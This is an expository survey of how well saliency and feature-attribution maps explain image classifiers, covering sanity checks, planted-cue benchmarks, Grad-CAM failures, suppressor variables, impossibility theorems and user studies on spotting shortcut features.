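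A correlation of about 0.4 can remain just because both maps contain the photo as a factor. Sundararajan and Taly multiplied the same digit image by two unrelated sets of random numbers, and the absolute values of the results had an average correlation of 0.42. Their reply shows that the signed values depend on the network, but anyone who sees only the absolute values still has reason to worry. They agree that the way these maps are displayed needs more work.

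Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object to the choice of images in the original test. If a photo contains one object in the centre, the map for a random network may highlight the object because nothing else is there. The map for a trained network that uses the object may highlight it too, so the two maps can look similar even if the method works perfectly. Yona and Greenfeld built a task in which each image combined two photos, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the original test, passed this one. For a trained network it highlighted the espresso, which determined the label, and for a random network it highlighted both photos.

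This objection applies to ordinary pet photos. If a single animal fills the picture, even a perfect method may produce similar maps for a good classifier and a random one, so we learn little about either from a highlighted animal.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that pure noise gets an excellent score on the scrambling test. One common similarity measure depends on how two maps vary together, and two unrelated patterns of noise don't. Gradient maps are noisy, which gives them an advantage. When Binder and colleagues instead blurred parts of photos and measured the effect on the output, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did clearly better than plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, the reverse of their order in the scrambling test.

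They also explain why part of an accurate map should sometimes stay the same. Write the network as $f(x) = g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ stands for the lower layers and $g$ for the upper layers that the test has scrambled. If $\phi$ doesn't respond to a pixel, $f$ can't respond to it, whatever the weights in $g$. A correct map must therefore leave that pixel dark before and after the scrambling. In one of their examples, a lake's surface and the grass stayed dark in this way.

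Despite these objections, the scrambling test is useful for rejecting a method that produces the same map for every network on every task. It can't rank the remaining methods, and passing it doesn't show that a method will find the cue a model relies on. Testing that requires comparing models that have learned different cues.

### A marker on the cars

Gradients and Grad-CAM did well in a small test of this kind. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* trains one network to tell cats from cars in tiny photos and a second on the same photos with a 5-by-5-pixel white square added to the top left corner of every car photo. The second network scored 98.0% on test photos with the marker and 63.0% on photos without it. The original network scored 83.5% with the marker and 86.5% without it.

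The textbook then records how often the brightest point of the map falls inside the marker area:

| Network and test photos | Gradient | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Original network, with the marker | 0% | 0% |
| Marker network, with the marker | 96% | 100% |
| Marker network, without the marker | 56% | 92% |

The marker was equally conspicuous for both networks, but the original network's maps never peaked on it. So salience alone did not determine where these two methods' maps peaked. The test was easy, though, because the marker identified every car in training, whereas the watermark in *Feature salience* was on only 80% of the dogs. The textbook also reports only the brightest point, so we can't tell whether there was weaker highlighting elsewhere.

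*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) varies the share of "dog" training photos that contain a patch. Its method traces a prediction back to regions of particular training photos. When more of the "dog" photos had the patch, networks more often mistook ships with the patch for dogs, and a larger share of the strongest values on the maps fell inside the patch. The maps therefore changed at least in the right direction as the networks relied more on the patch.

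### Labels decided by a coin toss

A model won't necessarily use a planted cue. In an earlier dataset of dogs and birds, every background matched the label, and its creators assumed that a correct map should highlight only the background. Zhou, Booth and colleagues trained a model on that dataset for *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) and found that it did well with the animal alone, with the background alone, and with both. They make a similar criticism of *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019), which compares the maps of pairs of models and reports that some methods are more likely than others to highlight unimportant features.

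They took photos of two similar bird species and labelled each photo by coin toss, so that nothing in the original photo could predict the label. Then they altered part of every photo labelled "positive", using one of five changes: a watermark, blur, noise, a colour shift or a brightness change. Only the alteration predicts the label, so a model that scores well above 50% on new photos must be using it.

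They trained 100 models this way, and 70% of them reached an accuracy above 95%. For these models, almost all of the importance should fall in the region $F$ where the alteration can appear:

$$\text{Attr}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_{i} |s_i|} \approx 1$$

Here $s_i$ is the map's value for pixel $i$. The region counts even in photos without the alteration, since the model can also use the alteration's absence.

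Zhou and colleagues tested gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP, which estimates each region's average contribution to the score over many combinations of visible regions. None consistently gave the region close to 100% of the importance. SHAP did best, but when the region covered 40% of the photo, SHAP gave it only 69% of the importance on average. A map with random values would give it 40%, so SHAP was about halfway between random and correct.

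The results also depended on the type of alteration. The maps often detected a watermark better when it was present than when it was missing, as in Google PAIR's demonstration. Only SHAP with watermarks clearly showed the expected steady rise in the region's share of importance as a model trained and came to rely more on the alteration. For the other combinations of method and alteration, the trend was weak or erratic. No method worked reliably on the less visible alterations, which a person is most likely to miss without a map.

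This test is more demanding than the white marker on the cars because it adds up the importance over the whole photo, and a map can have its brightest point in the right place but most of its colour elsewhere. Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before using a method on a real model, developers train a model that is certain to use a known cue and check that the method highlights it. For a cat-and-dog classifier, that could mean assigning the labels at random and adding the suspected shortcut, such as a collar or a lighter coat. Testing with a watermark would give little evidence of how well a method detects coat colour, since the methods handled the five alterations so differently.

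### Colour where the model cannot see

Grad-CAM has a further problem, even though it passes the scrambling test. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau built a network that can't use the bottom of a photo. They started with a standard design whose last convolutional layer produces feature maps of 14 by 14 cells, and permanently set to zero the weights connecting the bottom nine rows to the rest of the network. The remaining rows still respond to part of the area those nine rows cover, so the strip with no influence on the output was 54 pixels high, or 24% of the image. The network still ranked the right label first for 66.5% of ordinary test photos, compared with 71.5% without the restriction.

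They then made images with two objects of the same kind, one at the top and one in the invisible strip. Grad-CAM often highlighted both objects. They measured this by dividing the map's strength in the strip by the strength of the whole map, where strength is the square root of the summed squares. The correct score is 0, and an evenly coloured map would score 0.49. Grad-CAM scored 0.23 on one set of images and 0.22 on the other. Six of the seven related methods they tested also highlighted the strip, and the worst, EigenCAM, scored 0.52 and 0.56.

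The cause is the averaging step in Grad-CAM. Take a single feature map with two cells, one at the top of the photo and one at the bottom, and suppose that both have an activation of 3. The score rises by 2 for each unit of activation in the top cell and doesn't depend on the bottom cell at all. Grad-CAM averages the two gradients and uses the result for both cells:

$$\alpha = \frac{2 + 0}{2} = 1, \qquad L_{\text{top}} = 1 \times 3 = 3, \qquad L_{\text{bottom}} = 1 \times 3 = 3$$

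The two cells get the same colour. HiResCAM, a variant that multiplies each cell by its own gradient, gives them values of 6 and 0. It was the only method in the experiment that left the strip completely dark.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove a version of this result for a simple network with random weights and more than 20 filters. On average, Grad-CAM gives a positive value to any part of the photo that isn't black, even if the network can't use that part, and the guaranteed minimum increases with the part's brightness. The proof doesn't cover trained networks, so the experiment is still needed.

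If a dog's face were in the invisible strip and its body above it, Grad-CAM could colour the face even though covering the face would not change the output. Real networks seldom have such a strip, but many give different weight to the same feature in different places, and averaging the gradients hides these differences. The error doesn't occur in networks that average each feature map and pass the results straight to a single final layer, because the gradient is then the same in every cell of a feature map and averaging it loses nothing.

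## What can be proved about the limits of attribution?

The experiments so far tested particular methods on particular networks, so some of the failures may come from poor settings or an unlucky choice of network. A proof covers every case that meets its assumptions. Three such results concern heat maps, and small examples can explain them.

### The forehead as a light meter

Suppose a lamp lights one side of the animal's face in a set of photos, by an amount $d$ that varies from photo to photo. On that side, the muzzle is pale in dogs ($z = 1$) and dark in cats ($z = -1$), while the forehead has the same colour in both. If we measure brightness on a scale where light simply adds to colour, the classifier receives

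$$x_1 = z + d \ \text{(muzzle)}, \qquad x_2 = d \ \text{(forehead)}$$

The best model subtracts one from the other, $f = x_1 - x_2 = z$, which removes the light completely:

| Photo | Colour $z$ | Light $d$ | Muzzle $x_1$ | Forehead $x_2$ | $x_1 - x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog in dim light | 1 | −2 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| Cat in bright light | −1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |

The muzzle alone would be misleading here because the cat's muzzle is brighter than the dog's. The forehead is a suppressor because it contains no information about the label, but the model needs it to cancel out the effect of the light.

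The algebra comes from *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013). In the paper's version, one channel records a brain signal mixed with a distractor such as the heartbeat, and another records only the distractor. A surgeon who used large weights to locate a brain function could cut in the wrong place.

The gradient of $f$ is $(1, -1)$, so a map of absolute values colours the muzzle and the forehead equally. For the dog in dim light, with average brightness (0) as the baseline, Occlusion and Integrated Gradients both give the muzzle −1 and the forehead 2. The forehead then seems to be strong evidence for "dog" and the muzzle evidence against it.

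A suppressor can have a larger weight than an informative channel, even in the best possible model. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the informative channel had a correlation of 0.83 with the label, and the uninformative channel had a correlation of 0.04. The best linear combination of the two had a correlation of 0.92, and it gave the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one.

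Now suppose $x_1$ is the lawn, which is pale behind dogs and dark behind cats, and $x_2$ is the animal's face, which is equally bright in both species. The formulas stay the same. The classifier tells the animals apart by the lawn and uses the face only to correct for the lighting, yet half the colour on the gradient map falls on the face.

### Must a highlighted region be informative?

Haufe and several co-authors later turned this complaint into a formal requirement. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, define the statistical association property. A method has it if a feature $x_j$ gets a significant non-zero score $e_j$ only when the feature by itself is statistically associated with the label $y$:

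$$e_j \neq 0 \ \Rightarrow \ x_j \not\perp y$$

The symbol $\not\perp$ means "is not independent of". The muzzle meets the condition and the forehead doesn't, so a method with this property would have to leave the forehead dark.

Most popular methods lack the property. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) calculates the scores for a slightly more general problem, in which the noise in the two features is correlated but not identical. Gradients, Integrated Gradients, LIME, SHAP and basic LRP all give the suppressor a non-zero score whenever the noise is correlated. Counterfactual explanations also change the suppressor.

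Deletion tests can't detect the error because they also count the suppressor as important. If we put a patch of average brightness over the forehead of the dog in dim light, the output falls from 1 to −1 and the label changes to "cat", so a map that highlights the forehead does well on the test.

The methods that gave the suppressor exactly zero all use the statistics of the training data. One is the activation pattern, which Haufe and colleagues proposed as a remedy in their original paper. It replaces each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output:

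$$a_j = \mathrm{Cov}\big(x_j, f(x)\big)$$

Here the output is $z$, which varies with the muzzle but not with the light, so the pattern is $(1, 0)$. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends the idea to deep networks. Its method, PatternLocal, starts from a local linear approximation such as LIME's and converts the weights in a similar way. On a benchmark of synthetic images, it consistently outperformed other methods and assigned less importance to suppressors.

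These proofs assume a linear model and a suppressor that is completely independent of the label, though Wilming and colleagues do not expect real suppressors to be completely independent. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists lighting, weather and objects in front of the animal as possible suppressors in photos, but nobody knows how much they distort ordinary heat maps. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found the problem in simulations with many methods, but says that its extent in practice is hard to estimate and may vary a good deal between applications.

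### Should a map describe the model or the data?

One objection is that the model does use the forehead, because editing only the forehead changes the output. On this view, a map of the model's behaviour should highlight the forehead, and a method that leaves it dark describes the animals rather than the classifier.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) discusses this choice for two versions of SHAP. Both estimate what the model would do if some features were unknown, but they fill in the missing values differently. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) says the interventional version breaks the dependence between features, so only features the model uses get credit. The observational version keeps the correlations in the data. If all pale dogs wear collars, it can credit the collar even when the model responds only to the coat, because a collar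 makes a pale coat more likely. The 2020 paper concludes that the right choice depends on the application.

Wilming and colleagues found that both versions give the suppressor credit, so changing the version doesn't solve the suppressor problem. The activation pattern solves it but also has the collar problem. If the collar and coat always appear together, the collar has the same covariance with the output as the coat, even though removing the collar would not change the output.

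The association property also rules out some correct explanations. *cc-Shapley* (2026) argues that examining features one at a time isn't enough, because a combination can contain information that no single feature has. Suppose a dog's ears always point the same way, up or down, while a cat always has one up and one down. In both animals, each ear is up half the time. Neither ear alone predicts the label, but together they determine it. A method with the association property must give both ears a score of zero, even if the classifier uses nothing else. The paper argues that attribution needs causal knowledge of how the features came about.

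The objection is mostly right for someone who wants to know whether a classifier uses the face. When a map credits the forehead, it correctly describes how edits to the photo would change the classifier's output, but a reader would be wrong to conclude that the forehead helps distinguish dogs from cats.

"Uses" is also ambiguous here. A brighter lamp raises $x_1$ and $x_2$ together and leaves the output unchanged, but brightening only the forehead in an image editor changes the output. Haufe and colleagues therefore question whether "using a feature" is a clear notion. In their example, a hiring model with a non-zero weight on a protected attribute such as sex may be discriminating, or it may be removing the effect of that attribute from another input.

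A highlighted background is also ambiguous. It may be a shortcut, or it may be a suppressor, such as a wall the classifier uses to judge the light. *Feature salience* notes that a shortcut can hurt a model on new data, whereas a suppressor often helps it. A developer who trains a model to ignore every highlighted background could therefore make it worse.

### The same classifier with different logits

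A second problem arises because most maps explain a logit, while the classifier's decision depends only on the differences between logits. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, add the same function of the photo, $g(x)$, to every logit. The softmax formula cancels it:

$$\frac{e^{S_c + g}}{\sum_k e^{S_k + g}} = \frac{e^{g}\,e^{S_c}}{e^{g}\sum_k e^{S_k}} = P_c$$

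Adding the same function $g$ of the photo to every logit leaves all the probabilities and the training loss unchanged for every photo. But it also adds the gradient of $g$ to the gradient of each logit, and $g$ can be any differentiable function.

Take a classifier that decides only by a watermark, which it has learned to associate with cats. Let $w$ be the strength of the watermark and $v$ the brightness of the face, and add $g = 10v$ to both logits:

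| | Original | With $10v$ added |
|---|---|---|
| Dog logit | $-w$ | $10v - w$ |
| Cat logit | $w$ | $10v + w$ |
| Difference, dog minus cat | $-2w$ | $-2w$ |
| Gradient of the dog logit (face, watermark) | $(0, -1)$ | $(10, -1)$ |
| Gradient of the difference (face, watermark) | $(0, -2)$ | $(0, -2)$ |

With $w = 1$, both versions give "dog" a probability of 12%, however bright the face is. But the map for the second version falls almost entirely on the face. The same structure appeared in the invented husky and malamute logits, which shared the term $5h$ for the head.

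The result applies to any method that explains a single logit of a softmax classifier. Srinivas and Fleuret list the original gradient method, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM as examples. The result doesn't apply to a cat-and-dog classifier whose only output is the log-odds of "dog", because there is no second logit to cancel the change.

But real logit maps often trace the animal quite well, and Srinivas and Fleuret tried to find out why. A logit can also represent, up to a constant, the log probability of a photo among all photos with that label. The gradient of the dog logit then shows how to change a photo to make it more typical of dog photos. Srinivas and Fleuret suspected that ordinary training makes this hidden model of the data fairly accurate by accident.

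In one experiment, researchers trained networks on small photos of 100 kinds of objects and added a penalty that brings a network's hidden model of the photos closer to the real data. The gradient maps became more structured and did better in the researchers' tests, while making the hidden model less accurate had the opposite effect. But in the main comparison, the network with the penalty labelled 72.2% of test photos correctly, compared with 78.0% for the ordinary network. A clear outline of a dog on a map may therefore show that the network has learned what dog photos look like, but not necessarily what it uses to tell dogs from cats.

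An easy remedy is to explain the probability instead. With two labels, the gradient becomes

$$\frac{\partial P_{\text{dog}}}{\partial x} = P_{\text{dog}}\,P_{\text{cat}}\,\frac{\partial (S_{\text{dog}} - S_{\text{cat}})}{\partial x}$$

The added function drops out, so both versions in the table get the same map, with nothing on the face. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) recommends computing maps from the probabilities because they are the intended output and the logits are only a step towards them. Srinivas and Fleuret similarly advise that deletion tests measure the change in probability or accuracy, not in the logit.

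In practice, the choice between probabilities and logits is less clear. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that methods of the Grad-CAM family did better with probabilities, while methods such as Integrated Gradients did better with logits. Results for plain gradient methods fluctuated. This doesn't refute the argument, since ordinary training may rarely produce logits as misleading as those in the table. But a map should at least be labeled with the output it explains, and many aren't.

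Even when attribution uses probabilities, a model's gradient can change greatly while its output barely changes. For example, adding $0.001\sin(10{,}000\,v)$ to the output changes it by at most 0.001 but can change the gradient by as much as 10. Srinivas and Fleuret likewise show that gradients of the training loss can differ greatly between models whose losses are almost equal.

### When a score is no better than a guess

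*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) contains the most general of the three results. The result concerns methods that have completeness and linearity, two properties that the methods' inventors consider strengths.

A method is complete if the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the photo and its output for the baseline, or its average output if there are many baselines:

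$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - f(x')$$

A method is linear if the map for a sum of models is the sum of their maps. If such a method is applied to a model that adds up a separate function of each pixel, each pixel gets the score that its function would get alone. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties, while plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME don't have both.

Consider one pixel on the face with brightness 0.8 and a black baseline of 0. For a model that depends only on this pixel, completeness fixes the score at $f(0.8) - f(0)$. Linearity keeps it there when we add functions of other pixels. Here are four such models:

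| Model | Score of the pixel | Change in output if the pixel is 0.1 darker | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: $x$ | 0.8 | −0.1 | 1 |
| B: $\min(2x,\ 0.8)$ | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| C: $\min(3x,\ 1.6 - x)$ | 0.8 | +0.1 | −1 |
| D: $x(x - 0.8)$ | 0 | −0.07 | 0.8 |

Models A, B and C get the same score, although slightly darkening the pixel lowers A's output, leaves B's unchanged and raises C's. Model D gets a score of zero, although its output does depend on the pixel.

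Suppose a developer wants to use the score to decide whether a small change to the pixel affects the output. Any rule based on the score must treat A and B the same way because their scores are the same. If the rule answers "yes" with probability $p$, it is right about A with probability $p$ and about B with probability $1 - p$, which is no better than tossing a coin without looking at the map.

The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues generalises this. Let sensitivity be the chance of answering "yes" when the model does respond to the change, and specificity the chance of answering "no" when it doesn't, both in the worst case. For any rule based on complete and linear scores,

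$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \leq 1$$

which a random guess already achieves. One corollary covers spurious features, so it applies directly to the question of whether a model responds to a watermark. Others cover whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output.

The proof assumes that the class of possible models includes functions like B and C, a condition neural networks easily meet. It also assumes that the photo and the baseline are far enough apart for a function to behave one way near the photo and compensate elsewhere. The score of 0.8 is still correct as a measure of how much the output would change if the pixel turned black.

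*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) similarly proves from the axioms that no complete method can give zero to every feature that the model ignores for inputs close to the photo. In Model B, the flat stretch around 0.8 requires a score of 0, but completeness requires 0.8. Removing the baseline doesn't resolve the conflict. A model that always outputs 5 ignores every pixel, so every score should be 0, but without a baseline the scores would have to add up to 5.

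The main reply to the impossibility theorems is that they prove only that the scores can fail, not that the scores fail for most trained networks. If a developer knew that the output rises steadily from the black image to the photo, as in model A, the score would be conclusive. But ordinary training does not guarantee a steady rise, and in experiments with image classifiers, Bilodeau and colleagues found that inferences from the scores were close to guessing.

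The plain gradient escapes the theorem and separates all four models in the table, although it still describes only tiny changes.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues advise developers to begin with a precise question. For example, a developer could ask whether darkening the fur by up to 20% ever lowers the probability of "dog" by more than ten points, rather than whether the face is important. The developer can then run the classifier on many randomly altered copies of the image and look at the outputs. Bilodeau and colleagues prove how many runs are enough for a given reliability.

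The number of altered copies the developer needs to test depends largely on how rare the revealing alterations are. If a share $q$ of the possible alterations would expose the effect, the chance that none of $n$ randomly altered copies exposes it is $(1 - q)^n$. With $q$ at 1%, that chance is about 5% after 300 copies. A cue that appears only in one exact combination of thousands of pixels would be far harder to find by random sampling, so the developer still needs some idea of what to change.

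### Equally good models that use different cues

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are correlated in the data, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete all at once. "Complete" here means only that the ranking orders every pair of features. The proof takes four lines, and the proof-checking program Lean has verified it.

Suppose all the dogs in the training photos have pale coats and drooping ears, and all the cats have dark coats and pointed ears. One training run produces a model that uses mainly the coat, and another produces an equally accurate model that uses mainly the ears. A faithful ranking has to put the coat first for one model and the ears first for the other, but a stable ranking has to be the same for both. A ranking therefore can't be both faithful and stable unless it leaves the order of the two features open.

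The paper proposes averaging the attributions of many models and accepting that interchangeable features tie. That makes sense for learning about the data, but a developer checking one classifier wants to know which cue that classifier uses, and an average over other models doesn't show that. Giving up stability is the better choice in that case, but the developer then has to repeat the check whenever the model is retrained, because the new version may rely on the other cue.

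### Which steps the proofs block

The proofs block different steps in the argument from a map on the face to a model that uses the face:

| Step | What blocks it |
|---|---|
| The map reflects this model | A function added to every logit changes the gradient map but none of the probabilities. |
| The coloured region affects the output | Added functions can colour a region that has no effect on the label. With complete and linear methods, a high score is compatible with no response to small changes. |
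| The intended property of the region is what counts | The region may be a suppressor, which the model uses only to correct another input. |
| The same holds for other images, and no cue outside the region does the work | With complete and linear methods, a background cue can get a score of zero even though the model responds to it. |

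## Can people find an unknown shortcut by looking at heat maps?

A heat map can be useful even if it doesn't prove which cues a classifier uses, because it can lead a developer to suspect a cue that nobody had thought of. To find out how often this happens, researchers have deliberately built faulty classifiers and shown people the resulting heat maps. In one study almost everybody found the shortcut, but in others most participants couldn't decide whether the faulty model was any good.

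### Snow behind the wolves

The best-known success is the husky-and-wolf experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, in the paper that introduced LIME. They picked 20 training photos by hand so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On another 60 photos, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, pose or position.

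The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photos with the classifier's labels but without explanations. The classifier labelled eight photos correctly, but it labelled a husky in snow "wolf" and a wolf without snow "husky". The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same photos with LIME explanations and answered the same questions. Three independent evaluators decided by majority whether each student's answers mentioned the snow or the background.

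| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

At least 13 students therefore mentioned the snow only after seeing the explanations. All the students had speculated about other patterns beforehand, and they became more certain about the snow.

The conditions were favourable, though, because the snow rule fits all ten labels, including the two mistakes. An attentive student could work it out without a map, and nearly half at least suspected it. The same students answered twice, and no control group looked at the photos a second time without maps. The students also never judged a sound classifier, so we don't know whether LIME would have lowered their trust in that too.

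### Guessing the next label

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a better-controlled version with 242 people from an online crowd-work site. They tested whether people had understood a biased husky-and-wolf classifier well enough to predict its labels for new photos, rather than asking about trust.

In each of three rounds, people studied five photos with the classifier's labels, then predicted its labels for seven new photos without any maps. Half of the classifier's labels were wrong, so someone who just named the animal would predict the label correctly only about half the time. While studying, some groups saw heat maps, one group saw none, and a control group saw maps of whatever stood out in the photo, computed without the classifier.

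The researchers repeated the experiment with an ordinary ImageNet network and two labels that it often confuses, red fox and kit fox. The table shows how many labels people predicted correctly in the last round, in percent:

| Maps during the study phase | Husky and wolf | Red fox and kit fox |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 58.8 |
| Control maps, which ignore the classifier | 61.4 | 48.5 |
| Gradient | 73.3 | 58.2 |
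| Gradient multiplied by the input | 67.9 | 62.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 73.2 | 58.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0 | 61.4 |
| Occlusion | 78.1 | 55.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1 | 54.1 |

Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad helped significantly with the huskies and wolves over the three rounds. People who had studied Grad-CAM maps got about six of the last seven labels right, while people who had seen no maps got four or five. (Fel and colleagues later compared CRAFT with these same figures.) The control maps didn't help, so the benefit didn't come merely from looking at the photos more carefully. No method helped significantly with the foxes.

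This is good evidence that people can learn a background rule from maps. But half of the labels they studied were wrong, which is a strong hint of a problem. A developer whose test photos contain the shortcut sees mostly correct labels, so they don't get such a strong hint.

### Dogs in a bamboo forest

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, ran separate tests of the heat maps and of the people reading them. To test the maps, they pasted dogs onto images of bamboo forest and birds onto images of sky, then trained a network to tell dogs from birds. When shown test backgrounds with no animal in them, the network labelled 97% with the animal paired with that background in training, so it had learned the shortcut.

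They compared the maps with two versions of the correct map, both of which leave the animal dark. The strict version highlights the whole background, while the weighted version colours the background the way the same method colours it when there is no animal in the picture. They measured agreement with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the local patterns of light and dark in two images and is 1 when they are identical.

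With the weighted version, the similarity was between 0.78 and 0.98 for all 15 methods, but this comparison is lenient because each method helps to define the right answer it is scored against. With the strict version, 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.08. One of those two, VarGrad, had the highest score on the weighted version. The maps did mark the background, as the paper's examples also show, but how well they scored depends a good deal on which version is used.

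For the people, the researchers trained another network to recognise ten breeds of dog. To create a shortcut, they replaced the backgrounds in the training photos with scenes such as a waterfall, a canyon and a snowfield. The 54 participants played quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photos of four breeds at a time, with the network's labels and maps, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). These are the median ratings:

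| Maps shown | Normal model | Model with the background shortcut | Model trained with some wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 | 3 | 1 |

With gradient and SmoothGrad maps, the shortcut model's median rating was two points lower than the normal model's, so many people evidently noticed something. Most participants also said that the maps did not highlight the part of the photo they had expected. But the ratings varied widely, and some participants still recommended the shortcut model. With Integrated Gradients, the shortcut model did as well as the normal one.

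Participants rejected the model trained with wrong labels more firmly, overwhelmingly because its predictions were wrong. Adebayo and colleagues point out that people may have relied on the predictions because they know what dogs look like, and might rely on them less in a task where they have no expertise. Everyone who rated the models saw maps, so the study can't show how much the maps affected the ratings.

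### A tag, stripes and a blur

In these studies, the photos contained the shortcut, and it was easy to see. Two years later, the same group dropped both conditions in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022). They used X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees, and photos of ten dog breeds. In the training images for a single label, they planted one of three cues: a small text tag, a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background.

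To make sure that a model relied on the cue, they defined a spurious score. Let $j$ be the label tied to the cue, and let $\hat{y}(x)$ be the model's label for an image $x$ without the cue. Then

$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(\hat{y}(x \text{ with the cue added}) = j \;\big|\; \hat{y}(x) \neq j\big)$$

Suppose the tag goes with "beagle", and a model gives 200 untagged photos some other label. If adding the tag changes 180 of these labels to "beagle", the score is 0.9. The researchers called a model spurious if its score was above 0.85, and normal if its score was below 0.1 for every label and all three cues. Models in between belong to neither group. The spurious models in the experiment therefore nearly always follow the cue, which should make them the easiest to catch. Google PAIR's model with watermarks on half of the cats, for instance, was harder to diagnose than the one with watermarks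 on all of them.

The researchers then compared maps in four ways, again with SSIM:

| Measure | The two maps it compares | Meaning of a high value |
|---|---|---|
| Known spurious signal detection | The spurious model's map of an image with the cue, and an ideal map that highlights only the cue | The method shows a cue that is in the image |
| Cause for concern | The spurious and the normal model's maps of an image without the cue | The map gives no warning |
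| False alarm | The spurious and the normal model's maps of an image with the cue | The map doesn't separate the two models |
| False alarm against the ideal map | The normal model's map of an image with the cue, and the ideal map | The map highlights a cue that the model doesn't use |

As a rule of thumb, they treat values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. These are the results for the dog breeds:

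| Cue and measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag: known signal | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Tag: cause for concern | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| Tag: false alarm | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Tag: false alarm against the ideal map | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Blur: known signal | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Blur: cause for concern | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.71 |
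| Blur: false alarm | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.73 |

The spurious models' maps came fairly close to highlighting only the tag, but so did the normal models' maps, even though those models hardly responded to it. With plain gradients, the normal models' maps were even slightly closer to the ideal map (0.76) than the spurious models' maps were (0.71). A developer who sees a tag light up therefore learns very little about whether the model relies on it. *Feature salience* found the same with watermarks four years later. On the hand X-rays, the maps carried some information, because the gap was wider: Integrated Gradients scored 0.67 for the spurious models and 0.46 for the normal ones.

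The blur defeated every method, even on images that contained it. The best similarity to the ideal map was 0.35.

The cause-for-concern values are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give no warning when the cue is missing from the image. Yet by their own rule of thumb, a value around 0.4 means the two models' maps were not very similar. The shortcut may have changed the maps, or the maps of any two networks may differ that much.

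They also tested two other kinds of explanation. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes if somebody tested for them by name, but not the blur, and the scores for other concepts showed no sign of a problem. TCAV produced fewer false alarms than the maps. The second kind ranks the training images by their influence on a prediction. When the researchers tested an image with the cue, the top of the ranking filled with training images that had it too, but somebody had to choose such an image first. A common quality measure for these rankings, the share of top images with the correct label, went up for spurious models, which would make a faulty model look better.

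### Two hundred testers

The 2022 study also included 200 people, who again rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. About half had trained a machine-learning model before, while 52 said they had no familiarity with the field. The researchers told one randomly chosen group explicitly about possible spurious cues and told the other group nothing. The participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, influential training images, or only the model's predictions. The medians on the same five-point scale were:

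| Explanation | Uninformed, normal model | Uninformed, spurious model | Informed, normal model | Informed, spurious model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

No uninformed group rejected the spurious model. Among the informed groups, only the one with TCAV did.

The explanations had some effect on the uninformed participants. Those who saw only predictions gave the spurious model a median rating of 4, while all three groups that saw explanations gave it a median of 3, and the paper marks these results as statistically significant. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a team will probably release the model if its testers all answer "maybe".

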